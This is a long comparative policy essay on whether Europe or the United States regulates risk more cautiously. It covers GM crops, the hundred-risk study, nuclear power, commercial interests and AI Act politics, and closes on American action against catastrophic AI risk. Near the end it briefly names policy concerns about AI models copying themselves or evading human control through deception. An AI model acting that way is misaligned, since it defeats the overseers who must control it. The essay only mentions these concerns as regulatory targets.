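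The prediction about proof of safety has the most support, but it needs qualifying because the European record contains two different models. GM law keeps a plant off the market until officials authorise it. REACH mostly lets a company sell a chemical once it has submitted a file. A European AI law on the REACH model would make developers test their systems, document the results and submit them, but no official would have to agree that the system is safe. That would still be stricter than anything in the American tradition, where the comparable step under the original TSCA was a notice that usually contained no test data. But only a law on the GM model would count as demanding proof of safety.

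Leonelli's distinction gives a sharper prediction for the United States. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the proposed pathways to one are disputed. An agency that requires positive proof of a hazard and a pathway would therefore classify loss of control of AI as theoretical and do nothing about it, however large the possible loss. European officials could act on the concerns of a credible minority of scientists.

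The claim that Europeans will weigh catastrophe more heavily is much shakier. Its main support is the GM dispute, and the most convincing explanation of that dispute is that a scandal about beef had made Europeans stop believing official reassurances. On that explanation, the scandal changed how likely they thought harm was. The same should happen with AI only if Europeans still distrust the people who vouch for it, and it would apply equally to Americans who distrusted them. A proper test would compare Europeans and Americans who think a catastrophe equally likely, and see whether the Europeans would give up more to avoid it.

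Vogel and Morag-Levine disagree about whether the gap will last. If Vogel is right, it depends on voters and parties as well as on legal criteria, and it could close or even reverse, as it did around 1990. Lasting American demand for protection from AI, with leaders in both parties willing to meet it, would be enough to start such a shift. If Morag-Levine is right, the lasting difference is in how far judges let officials act on uncertain evidence. The United States could then pass a strict AI law without refuting her, and the test of her view would be how that law fared when a developer challenged it in court.

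## The view that both sides are cautious selectively: a hundred risks and nuclear power

Vogel built his history from disputes that were already famous, and his main critics think this was a mistake. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), 27 American and European experts compared a much wider range of risks. The editors were Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University; Michael Rogers, a former adviser to the European Commission; James Hammitt, a Harvard economist; and Peter Sand, an environmental lawyer in Munich. In one chapter, the political scientist Brendon Swedlow and four co-authors tested statistically whether Europe or the United States had been more cautious, and found no significant overall difference. Each had been very cautious about some risks and relaxed about others.

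Governments rarely quarrel in public about risks they regulate about equally strictly, such as those from buses and carpets, so a history of transatlantic quarrels exaggerates the gap between Europe and the United States. It also makes Europe look like the cautious side, because European restrictions on American beef and crops caused the best-known quarrels of the 1990s. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, add that readers accept this conclusion too easily because it matches a story they already believe. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, finds that story in an 1887 tale by Oscar Wilde, in which an American family buys a haunted English house and offers the ghost oil for its squeaking chains.

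### Drawing and scoring a hundred risks

For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to find every study of risk perception and every ranking of risks published in English in the United States or Europe since 1970. They found 403 lists with 11,992 entries. After removing risks from other regions and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from nuclear power to police work. They drew 100 of these at random, regardless of how serious or well known they were.

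Two researchers then separately scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave +1 if European regulation was stricter that year, −1 if American regulation was stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or they could not tell. Scoring every year also captures who regulated first, since a government that acts ten years before the other gets ten years of scores in its direction. Each score had a confidence weight from 0 to 3, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion. For Europe they looked at EU rules and the strictest national ones. For the United States they used federal rules unless a state had acted earlier or more strictly.

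A risk's final score is easy to misread because it is an average over 35 years, scaled by the researchers' confidence. If Europe was stricter from 1990 to 2004, the two sides were equally strict before that, and the researchers' confidence was 2 out of 3, the score is 15 × ⅔ ÷ 35, or 0.29. Genetic engineering scored +0.29. Such a modest score could describe a large and lasting gap that opened partway through the period, because the researchers recorded only which side was stricter, not by how much.

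### Two ways of counting the results

In their summary of the book *The Reality of Precaution*, which has the same title, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) group 100 risks by average score. The United States was more precautionary on 36 and Europe on 31. The two were equal on 21, and the researchers could not score the remaining 12. Negative scores mean the United States was more precautionary, and positive scores mean Europe was. Smoking scored −0.51, air pollution −0.33 and vaccine side effects −0.57, while formaldehyde at work scored +0.37, sea level rise +0.52 and drinking and driving +0.83.

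The average over all 100 risks was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, and neither is significantly different from zero. American rules were stricter in the few broad categories that had a statistically significant difference (alcohol, tobacco and drugs; recreation; and, without the weights, pollution).

Vogel's claim is about change, so an average over 35 years cannot test it. If the United States was stricter for the first 20 years and Europe for the last 15, the average without confidence weights is −0.14 and the risk counts as a case of greater American precaution, even though it shows the reversal Vogel describes. Hammitt and colleagues therefore also sorted the risks by their pattern over time.

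| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout, including the 12 without information | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European precaution | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American precaution | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe were full reversals, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. One risk reversed in the opposite direction. In the other cases, one side either caught up or pulled ahead from equality.

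Europe still became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, most strongly on ecological risks. But by 2004 its lead was under 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The change over the whole period is about what would result if three to six risks in a hundred had reversed and the rest had not changed. By the table's rough count, leaving aside the 12 risks with mixed patterns, Europe was stricter on 25 risks at the end of the period, the United States was stricter on 21, and they were level on 42.

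### Beef, blood and spray cans

The book's case studies include several important risks on which the United States was more cautious than Europe. In 1989 each side was more cautious about a different risk from beef. An EU ban on beef treated with growth hormones took effect that January, while American regulators considered all the hormones safe. In July the United States banned cattle and some cattle products from Britain because of mad cow disease, although nobody had found a case in an American herd. The EU did not ban British beef until March 1996, a week after the British government linked the disease to human deaths, and it lifted the ban fully in 1999. But the United States did not prohibit feeding cattle remains to cattle until 1997, nine years after Britain did.

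The American rules on blood were stricter still. In August 1999 the FDA told blood banks to reject donors who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, in case they had eaten infected beef and could pass on the human form of the disease. In 2001 it proposed to cut the limit to three months and add a five-year limit for the rest of Europe. The FDA called its rule a "precautionary measure" and admitted that nobody had documented a transmission through blood. Wiener and Rogers report that European officials called the risk "theoretical", whereas Leonelli attributes such language to American regulators.

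The rule also carried a health risk, because it reduced the supply of blood to hospitals. The American Red Cross expected to lose about 2% of donors under the 1999 rule, and estimates of the loss under the 2001 version ranged from 5% to 8% of the national supply. New York would also have lost the quarter of its blood that it imported from Europe. Wiener (2014) asks whether the rule was a false positive. The FDA was right that the infection could spread through transfusions, as British doctors reported a probable case in 2003 and eventually identified four. But four is a small number even for Britain, where exposure was by far the highest, and the FDA dropped the restriction in 2022.

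One explanation is that people fear what they can easily remember. HIV contaminated blood supplies in the United States and France in the 1980s, so the FDA had good reason to fear being slow again. The French scandal was worse, and courts there convicted officials for it. Yet in 2000 France decided to keep accepting donors who had travelled to Britain, because it was short of blood. Britain could not have copied the American rule without turning away nearly all its own donors, so it filtered white cells out of donated blood and imported plasma instead. The rules seem to have depended at least as much on what each country could do without as on what it remembered.

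After years of official reassurance, Britain swung to the other extreme. In 1997 it banned the sale of beef on the bone, although its own agriculture ministry estimated that this beef carried about a 5% chance of causing one extra human case in the whole country per year, a risk of roughly one in a billion per person. The ban plainly did not result from a belief that harm was likely.

Fine particles, the soot and dust that lodge deep in the lungs, kill far more people than mad cow disease. In 1997 the EPA limited them to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The EU's first binding limit, of 25, took effect in 2015. European governments had meanwhile encouraged diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide but more soot. Fabry and Garbasso report that diesels rose from 28% to over 52% of new cars in the EU between 2000 and 2010, against about 1% in the United States. Europe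 was more cautious about climate change than about air pollution. The gap between the two limits has since narrowed. A 2024 EU law lowers the limit to 10 by 2030, while the EPA lowered its own to 9 in 2024 but asked a court the next year to strike that limit down.

Wiener describes the Clean Air Act as both precautionary and driven by evidence, since regulators must review the science every five years. On this account, demanding evidence does not always weaken rules. As evidence of harm from fine particles accumulated, American regulators lowered the limits.

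The United States also moved first on CFCs, as Vogel himself records. Its 1978 ban on CFC aerosols cut American CFC consumption by about half. Between 1974 and 1985, American use of the two main CFCs fell by about 45%, while European use rose by 10%. Scientists then reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and in 1987 governments on both sides of the Atlantic agreed to the Montreal Protocol. By 1997 it had almost eliminated CFCs in the United States and Europe.

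Ozone depletion and climate change are similar problems, since both involve stable gases that collect in the atmosphere for decades. Yet the United States led on ozone and Europe led on climate, so a general difference in how they weigh long-term, irreversible harm cannot explain both cases. The party in power does not reliably predict a government's position either, since the Reagan administration disliked regulation but supported the Montreal Protocol.

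### Nuclear power

Nuclear power can reasonably be classified as an example of either European or American caution, depending on whether one looks at safety rules, construction or bans. Germany's decision to close its reactors suggests that Europe is more cautious, but in 2002 Wiener and Rogers listed nuclear energy among the risks on which the United States was stricter.

Europe and the United States have similar nuclear safety rules. According to Fabry and Garbasso, neither side's regulations use the term "precautionary principle", but both contain a lot of precaution. Regulators on both sides estimate the probability of chains of failures that could lead to an accident. They require defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that no single failure releases radiation. They also require operators to keep exposure as low as is reasonably achievable, even when it is already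 below the legal limit.

Nuclear waste is a partial exception. The EPA limited the radiation dose that people living near a proposed repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada could receive over the next 10,000 years. In 2004 a court ruled that this period was too short, and the EPA extended the standard to a million years. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, largely because Nevada opposed it. Finland approved construction of its own repository in 2015.

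The two sides diverged most in construction. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the era in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates were high, and reactors took ever longer to build. Safety requirements that kept changing during construction contributed to the delays, but no federal law prohibited new reactors. California passed one of the strictest American nuclear laws in 1976, barring new reactors pending federal approval of a way to dispose of the waste. Safety was a federal matter, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's motive was economic.

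France took the opposite course at the same time. In March 1974, a few months after the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large reactor programme to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil. The state-owned utility connected 58 reactors of a few standard designs to the grid between 1977 and 1999, and nuclear power came to supply about 70% of French electricity. Protests were large, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977. But the government and a single public company made the decisions, so opponents had few ways to block them. In the United States, dozens of separate utilities had to justify each plant to investors, state commissions and the courts.

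Germany took more than twenty years to abandon nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. It halted the oldest reactors at once, and parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas slightly delayed the closure of the last three, which shut on 15 April 2023. Bavaria did not face the kind of earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Fukushima, but the accident may have persuaded Germans that unlikely failures do happen in rich countries with competent engineers. Germany also already had a strong Green party and a long anti-nuclear movement.

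France saw the same accident, checked its reactors and kept them running. France and Germany share a border and the same EU treaties, which include the precautionary principle, so a European attitude to risk does not easily explain nuclear policy. Austria and Italy make that explanation even harder to support, because Austrian voters stopped their only reactor from opening in 1978 and Italy had closed all of its reactors by 1990, decades before Germany did.

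The hundred-risk study's method would also handle this poorly. It compares the strictest rules on each side, so it would use Germany or Austria for Europe and California for the United States, and the result would probably be close to a tie. That is a fair summary of the law, but it leaves out France, which has more reactors than any other country in Europe.

Policy in both Europe and the United States has recently moved in favour of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on licences for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. In the same month Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law. France plans at least six new large reactors, although German operators are dismantling their existing ones. The shift owes more to worries about energy supply and the climate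 than to any discovery that reactors are safer than people thought, so policy has changed much more than estimates of the risk.

### The argument with Vogel's defenders

Vogel replied that he had meant to cover only important health and safety risks caused by business, and that the random sample gives snowboarding the same weight as smoking. The sociologist Adam Burgess, reviewing both books, wrote that the study missed the larger pattern. He thought it had the better evidence but still leaned towards Vogel, because he regards precaution as part of how Europe defines itself. He also argued that many precautionary policies are symbolic, which a count of regulations will not capture.

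Wiener and colleagues went back to their sample to test the point about business. On a preliminary count, business directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and those 80 include all five of the reversals Vogel describes. Counting only those 80 risks raises the share of reversals from 5% to 6%. They also object that Vogel's boundary is arbitrary. For instance, he excludes mad cow disease in blood, although farms, feed companies and blood banks were all involved.

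They reply that if importance is measured by deaths and illness, the greatest risks in either book are tobacco and fine particles, and American rules on both have been stricter since 1990. They concede that climate change is a counterexample. But they think it highly implausible that the risks on which Europe became stricter relative to the United States are so much more important than the others that weighting by importance would prove Vogel right.

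That last argument is too confident. If a full reversal counts as two steps and any other change as one, the 21 risks that moved towards Europe moved 26 steps and the 14 that moved towards the United States moved 15, an average shift of 0.11 towards Europe over the 100 risks. Giving each of the 21 three times the weight of any other risk raises that shift to 0.44, while giving the 14 that weight instead produces a shift of about 0.15 towards the United States. People can reasonably disagree by more than a factor of three about how much a risk matters, so the weights can change even the direction of the result, and neither side has supplied them for the whole sample.

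Measuring importance by deaths also works badly for catastrophic risks. Tobacco ranks high because it kills many people every year, but a technology that has killed nobody and might kill millions ranks at the bottom until the disaster happens. Vogel's alternative, political salience, works no better because it brings back the bias towards famous disputes.

The reply to Burgess is that he confuses what Europeans say about themselves with what their governments do. The study is persuasive on this point about past rules. But if European leaders believe that Europe regulates early, they may regulate a new technology early to live up to that image, and a sample that ends in 2004 cannot rule this out for later technologies.

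Wiener and colleagues also dispute Vogel's claim that changing criteria for judging risk helped to turn the United States away from precaution around 1990. American presidents had required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations since the Carter and Reagan years, at least a decade earlier, and the EU began adopting the same practice in 2001. If cost-benefit analysis restrains precaution, the timing fits the opposite of Vogel's account. This objection matters because the criteria were the most promising part of his account for predicting AI policy.

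European courts may also be less permissive toward regulators than the stereotype implies. In *Pfizer* (2002), which Wiener discusses, an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the EU's scientific committee had advised against one. The judges held that officials could act before they had conclusive evidence, but that a measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" and must be adequately supported by the available data. This standard is lower than the one American judges applied to asbestos, but an AI developer challenging a European rule on loss of control would probably still cite it.

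### Limits of the study

The best-known limitation is that all risks are weighted equally, and the way the list was built makes this worse, because a hazard that appears in the literature under several names had several chances of being selected. The sample contains four entries on genetic engineering and biotechnology, each scored +0.29, and three on amusement parks and their rides, each scored −0.26, so these are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

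Hammitt and colleagues compared the rules that governments announced, not how well they enforced them. They searched mainly in English, and old European rules were harder to find than old American ones. That could have made the United States look stricter in the 1970s than it was and exaggerated the slight later shift towards Europe. On the other hand, they recorded a tie whenever they could not decide, which biased the study towards finding no difference. The two scorers differed by about 0.1 on average, roughly as much as the whole shift they were trying to measure, although both found the same trend. They acknowledge all of these problems and call the comparison "broad but shallow".

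The scores stop in 2004. REACH, the EU's major expansion of chemical regulation, came two years later and would probably move some of the scores on chemicals towards Europe. The study also covers little new digital technology. The item closest to AI, "social/ethical/cultural impacts of technology", is one of the 12 that the researchers could not score, and they found no specific rules for it on either side. The study recorded it as a tie, like any other case without information, but people exposed to a risk are in a very different situation when neither side has acted than when both are strict.

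These weaknesses count more against the claim that the two sides are equally cautious overall than against the claim that they are cautious selectively. The case studies support selectivity on their own, and Vogel reaches the same conclusion on nearly every case that both books cover. If the United States was stricter on soot and on blood donors who had spent time in Britain, and Europe was stricter on hormones in beef and on carbon dioxide, then Europe was not uniformly more cautious.

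### What this view predicts for AI

None of these authors applied their view to AI, but it fairly clearly implies that knowing Europe was stricter about GM crops would give a forecaster almost no information about AI. If AI were a typical new risk, the best starting point would be the 2004 count, in which Europe was stricter on 25 risks and the United States on 21. On that basis, either side would be about equally likely to be stricter on AI, with a good chance of a tie.

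Wiener and colleagues attribute differences in precaution to the particular crises, actors and institutions involved in each risk. For AI, a forecaster should therefore ask which country suffers the first frightening accident, who has the power to respond, and what a restriction would cost there. The view predicts when rules will come better than which side will adopt them, because the same shock can affect countries differently. The Fukushima accident led Germany, but not France, to close reactors. A serious AI accident would probably lead to new rules somewhere, but not necessarily in the country where it happened.

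This view also predicts that the stricter side will vary from one AI risk to another, just as the United States was stricter about one hazard in beef and Europe about another. Strict European rules on facial recognition or biased hiring would therefore be poor evidence that Europe will be strict about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Because the comparison counted state laws, a strict AI law in California would be evidence of American caution even if Congress did nothing. The authors also think the two systems constantly borrow from each other, as when the EU based its market in carbon permits on an American scheme for sulphur dioxide. A rule that works in Brussels or Sacramento could spread to the other side within a few years, so a difference observed at one time may not last.

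Because this view allows either side to be stricter on a given risk, it is hard to refute, and a single AI law cannot refute it. The view would be weaker if Europe regulated most AI harms earlier and more strictly than the United States, including harms that had caused no particular alarm in Europe, because a general European disposition toward caution would then be the simpler explanation. It would gain support if each side were stricter on some harms and the pattern followed local accidents and politics.

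## The view that commercial and security interests decide

A simpler explanation than tradition or local scares for several of the cases already described is that governments were strict where they had little to lose. The only European countries that banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s made no CFCs, Europe's looser limit on soot suited its many diesel drivers, and France kept its blood donors because it was short of blood. On this view, what looks like a national attitude to risk mostly reflects the interests of those who stand to gain or lose from a technology, and it changes when those interests change.

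Some cases don't fit this view. American companies made CFCs on a large scale when Congress acted against them in 1977, and the EU had one of the world's largest chemical industries when it adopted REACH. But the view can explain why countries adopt opposite rules even if their people think about risk in the same way. In the earlier example, a technology has a benefit of 100 and could cause a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, so the expected loss is 50. If companies and customers in one country would receive 80 of the benefit, its government expects a net gain of 30 and allows the technology. If those in another country would receive only 20 and face the same danger, its government expects a net loss of 30 and bans it.

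### Who gained from GM seed

The first GM crops to sell widely either made their own insecticide or survived spraying with a particular weedkiller, so they competed with other companies' chemicals. Around 2000, sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10% as farmers spent the money on GM seed instead, according to *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015). Many of the chemical companies affected were European, while most of the companies selling the seed were American. This gave the US government a reason to promote GM seed exports and European governments a reason to worry about their pesticide exports.

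Consumers had little reason to get involved. Insect-resistant crops save the average American less than $2 a year, according to Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) in *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology*. The total across the population is more than half a billion dollars, but a company about to lose a profitable pesticide has far more reason to lobby legislators than any individual consumer does. The paper also repeats Graff and the economist David Zilberman's 2004 argument that Europe had few people pressing to extend patents to engineered plants because few of the inventors in this field were European.

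European farmers had mixed interests. Europe grew about 6% of the world's maize and 1% of its soya, and its small, crowded fields would have made it expensive to separate GM crops from others. Jackson and Anderson (2005), in *What's behind GM food trade disputes?*, modelled the world economy to estimate who gained from the EU's halt in approvals. They assumed that GM seed raised productivity by 7.5% for maize and similar grains and by 6% for oilseeds such as soya. When they modelled an EU ban on these crops from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the income of European farm households rose by 0.74% and that of American ones fell by 0.36%. When European farmers grew GM crops too, their incomes fell by 0.05%, because crop prices fell by more than their costs did. In the model, the ban cost the EU as a whole about $3.1 billion a year, leaving aside any value its consumers put on avoiding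 GM food.

If farmers had a lot of influence, one would expect a policy that costs the public billions and benefits farmers. Jackson and Anderson say only that European farmers would not have been unhappy with the policy. Their own trade figures also suggest that the model exaggerates the gain. The American share of the EU's maize imports fell from 64% in 1995–97 to 2% in 1999–2001, but Argentina's share rose from 18% to 72%, even though it also grew GM crops. The United States still supplied 42% of the imported soya. European farmers therefore got much less protection than a complete ban would have given them.

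Graff and colleagues add that the companies selling GM seed can also profit from strict rules, because expensive approval keeps smaller rivals out. Between 2002 and 2006, Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco had the only approved insect-resistant cotton in India, although no Indian patent protected the gene. Other seed companies could legally breed the gene into their own varieties, but each variety needed its own safety approval. Repeating the tests would have cost millions of rupees, so nearly all these companies paid for access to Monsanto's data.

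Graff and colleagues argue from this that established companies benefit when the public stays uneasy about GM crops, and they ask whether the policy process partly produced European opinion. They establish a motive, but do not show that any company encouraged unease among European consumers.

### Whether consumers moved first

*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, Vogel's 2001 paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, had already found little influence by producers. Graff and colleagues cite research in which European and American attitudes did not differ significantly at first. But in a 1995 survey that Vogel reports, 21% of Americans considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 38% of French people, 39% of Britons, 57% of Germans, 60% of Austrians and 85% of Swedes. American GM soya did not reach Europe until 1996, so these differences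 came before the trade dispute.

European companies also did not act as the theory predicts. Novartis, Zeneca, AgrEvo and Rhône-Poulenc were developing their own GM crops, and the industry opposed mandatory labels and wanted light approval rules. The French government backed GM maize in 1996 with the support of the seed industry and the main farmers' union, and in June 1997 France was the only member state to vote for growing it. European livestock farmers fed their animals on imported soya, so shutting out American supplies would have raised their costs.

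In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), the political scientist Thomas Bernauer studied the same interest groups and also rejected protectionism as the explanation. He argues that public outrage came first and gave European campaigners support that their American counterparts lacked. The campaigns frightened supermarkets and food processors, which depend on their customers' goodwill. These companies moved towards strict rules and away from the biotechnology firms, which split the industry. In the United States the outrage was weaker and the industry stayed united. The EU's structure also favoured strict rules, because sceptical member states could restrict GM products at home, and the others accepted stricter common rules to keep the single market intact.

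Commercial interests still matter in this account, but they follow public opinion. Zilberman and colleagues partly agree. They give weight to the food scares of the 1990s, and they cite research suggesting that consumers and companies adapt to strict rules and then resist any change. Commercial interests may therefore better explain why Europe kept its GM rules than why it adopted them.

In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the best-known American GM seed business, which provides a further test. If the nationality of companies decided policy, the EU should have become friendlier to the crops Monsanto sold. But the exemption the EU created for gene-edited plants in 2026 excludes herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, the traits on which Monsanto built its business.

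### France, Germany and Italy in November 2023

The clearest case for the commercial view in AI policy is an attempt by the EU's three largest countries to weaken the AI Act in the last weeks of negotiations. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that other companies build products on. In mid-November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing this. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms" (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, Reuters). They argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Euractiv (2023), which also saw the paper, reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions.

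*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that France had held nearly the opposite position 18 months earlier, when it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and a new Paris company, Mistral, had raised €105 million to build its own models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer that had announced a funding round of about $500 million earlier that November. The three governments wrote that they wanted European companies to be able to compete in a global AI race.

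ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of giving in to the technology industry. Industry pressure probably played a part, but two details don't fit the idea that each government was simply protecting a national company. Italy signed the paper although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. An earlier proposal would also have made the code binding only on the largest providers, which were mainly American, and a government that just wanted to hamper foreign rivals should have welcomed it. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, the three governments objected because customers might then trust smaller European providers less.

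The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the three governments lost on the main point. The Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with systemic risk, with fines for breaches. But the governments still got much of what they wanted. By default, the heavier duties apply only above a threshold of computing power, and the models Mistral had released were far below it. Many open-source models are exempt from some of the lighter duties, and developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented, but all the member states endorsed the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some members of the European Parliament who had heard many appeals to European independence.

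### Rivalry with China and the 2025 retreat from safety

Governments that see AI as a contest have another reason to discount caution. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2%, which makes the expected loss 200, and the benefit is 100. A ban looks right. But if there is a 70% chance that a rival will build the same technology anyway, with the same danger to everyone, a ban gives up the benefit and still leaves an expected loss of 140. Going ahead leaves a net expected loss of 100, so the government should go ahead, even though it is as worried about catastrophe as before.

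This argument depends on the home system adding no danger of its own. If each system carries a separate 2% risk, building one while the rival may build another raises the expected loss to about 337. The net loss from going ahead is then 237, against 140 for the ban, so the ban is better again. The rival might also be less than 70% likely to build if the first country stopped. People who use the race with China as a reason to regulate less usually assume that restraint at home would neither remove much danger nor influence the rival, and either assumption could be false.

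The language of international meetings changed as this view would predict. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), whose members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, published a code of conduct for AI developers. It covered testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". It dealt mainly with the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

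The retreat happened on both sides of the Atlantic. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the government also told it to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. In Brussels, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act.

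Kraus attributes the shift to the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of useful results. American leaders were openly thinking about China. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in Nvidia's shares. European leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States, and some may have softened their language to avoid a quarrel with a president who was threatening tariffs over digital rules. These motives cannot be told apart from the texts alone, because each would have produced the same words. But Trump's election cannot be the whole explanation, since France had turned against rules for foundation models a year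 before it.

Summit texts are weak evidence about rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than two months after the G7 statement. The renaming of Britain's institute also changed less than it may seem to. The institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech but kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Security officials have their own reasons to worry about misuse of AI, so a government can stop talking about safety and still care a good deal about some catastrophic risks.

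### Two French reversals and the American states

The commercial view is best at explaining why a country or the EU changes its position. Between 2022 and 2023 France kept the same president, the same courts and the same EU treaties, so a legal tradition cannot explain why it reversed its position on foundation models. Europe's gene-editing law and its decision to abandon the revision of REACH also came when leaders were worried about industry. The selective view is right that some particular event should lie behind each change, but the commercial view specifies what kind of event to look for.

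France also reversed itself on GM crops, though in the other direction. In 1999, two years after its lone vote for GM maize, it joined four other governments in blocking new approvals. French seed and chemical companies had as much to gain in 1999 as in 1997, but the public mood had changed. The two reversals suggest that commercial interests decide when the public is not paying much attention. Consumers did not revolt over foundation models in 2023, and a few officials and founders could settle the French position among themselves.

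The American states are harder to explain this way. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, yet it has passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, as has New York. If resistance to regulation followed commercial stakes, California should have been the last state to pass one. A defender of this view could reply, as with GM seed, that large developers can easily afford to comply and may welcome rules that burden small competitors more. Zilberman and colleagues observe that large biotechnology companies tend to accept stricter procedures than start-ups do, and Mistral was a small company when it made its complaint in 2023.

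The reply is plausible but makes the view much harder to test. If both strict and lax rules count as victories for the leading companies, no rule could be evidence against the view. To test it, someone would have to estimate in advance what a rule would cost each company and then check who supported it. A rule that only requires documents costs a frontier developer very little, but one that could delay a release by six months might cost it billions. A state that imposed the second kind of rule on its own largest companies would clearly be acting against their interests.

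Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that the timing of regulation affects which commercial interests shape it. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025), he says that Europe regulates an industry while it is small, when the established businesses it threatens dominate the debate, as banks do in the debate over cryptocurrency. The United States waits until the industry matters, and by then it is strong enough to shape its own rules. This argument fits the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before Europe had a company like Mistral. It fits the events of 2023 less well, because the French government readily listened to Mistral when the company was only a few months old.

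### Predictions from commercial and security stakes

If this view is right, Europe's record on GM crops is a poor guide to how it will treat AI, and it is much more useful to know which companies would pay for each rule. Within the EU, we should expect the governments most opposed to strict rules on frontier models to be those with a domestic developer or some hope of one. We should also expect legislators to tend to set thresholds just high enough to exempt their domestic companies, and Europe to find it easier to be strict about products it mostly imports.

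On this view, governments' positions should change with their industries' prospects, sometimes towards stricter rules. European caution should weaken while leaders believe that Europe can catch up, because strict rules seem to threaten the companies they are trying to build. If they gave up that hope, most of the cost of strict rules on developers would fall on foreign companies, so leaders would have less reason to avoid such rules, though European businesses that depend on imported models would still object. The same reasoning suggests that a European company with a frontier model would make its government less cautious, even if the company's success made the technology no safer.

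The security half of the view implies that governments will prefer precautions that do not slow them down relative to a rival, such as testing models for weapons knowledge and protecting them from theft. Governments would be less willing to adopt rules against loss of control, because the strictest of these would require a developer to stop or wait, and a government in a race will want its rival to stop too. Such rules would therefore probably come through an agreement between the leading countries, if they came at all.

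Bernauer's evidence suggests when these predictions would fail. European supermarkets accepted GM soya until their customers objected, and then they helped to remove it from sale. Banks, hospitals and schools that buy AI systems could turn against the developers in the same way after a frightening accident. There would be stronger evidence against the view if a government with leading AI developers imposed rules that actually delayed their models, without a public scare or any promise that its rivals would do the same.

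## What American governments have done about catastrophic AI risk

American governments have done a fair amount about catastrophic AI risk, though unevenly. This is more than one would expect if either tradition or commercial interest decided policy, since the United States has a permissive reputation and most of the leading AI developers. California and New York have passed laws about the risk, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to take its two newest models offline. Congress has passed no comparable law, and as of early December 2026 no federal rule requires developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

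### Washington from 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry in emergencies. Developers had to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order was mainly about models that could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

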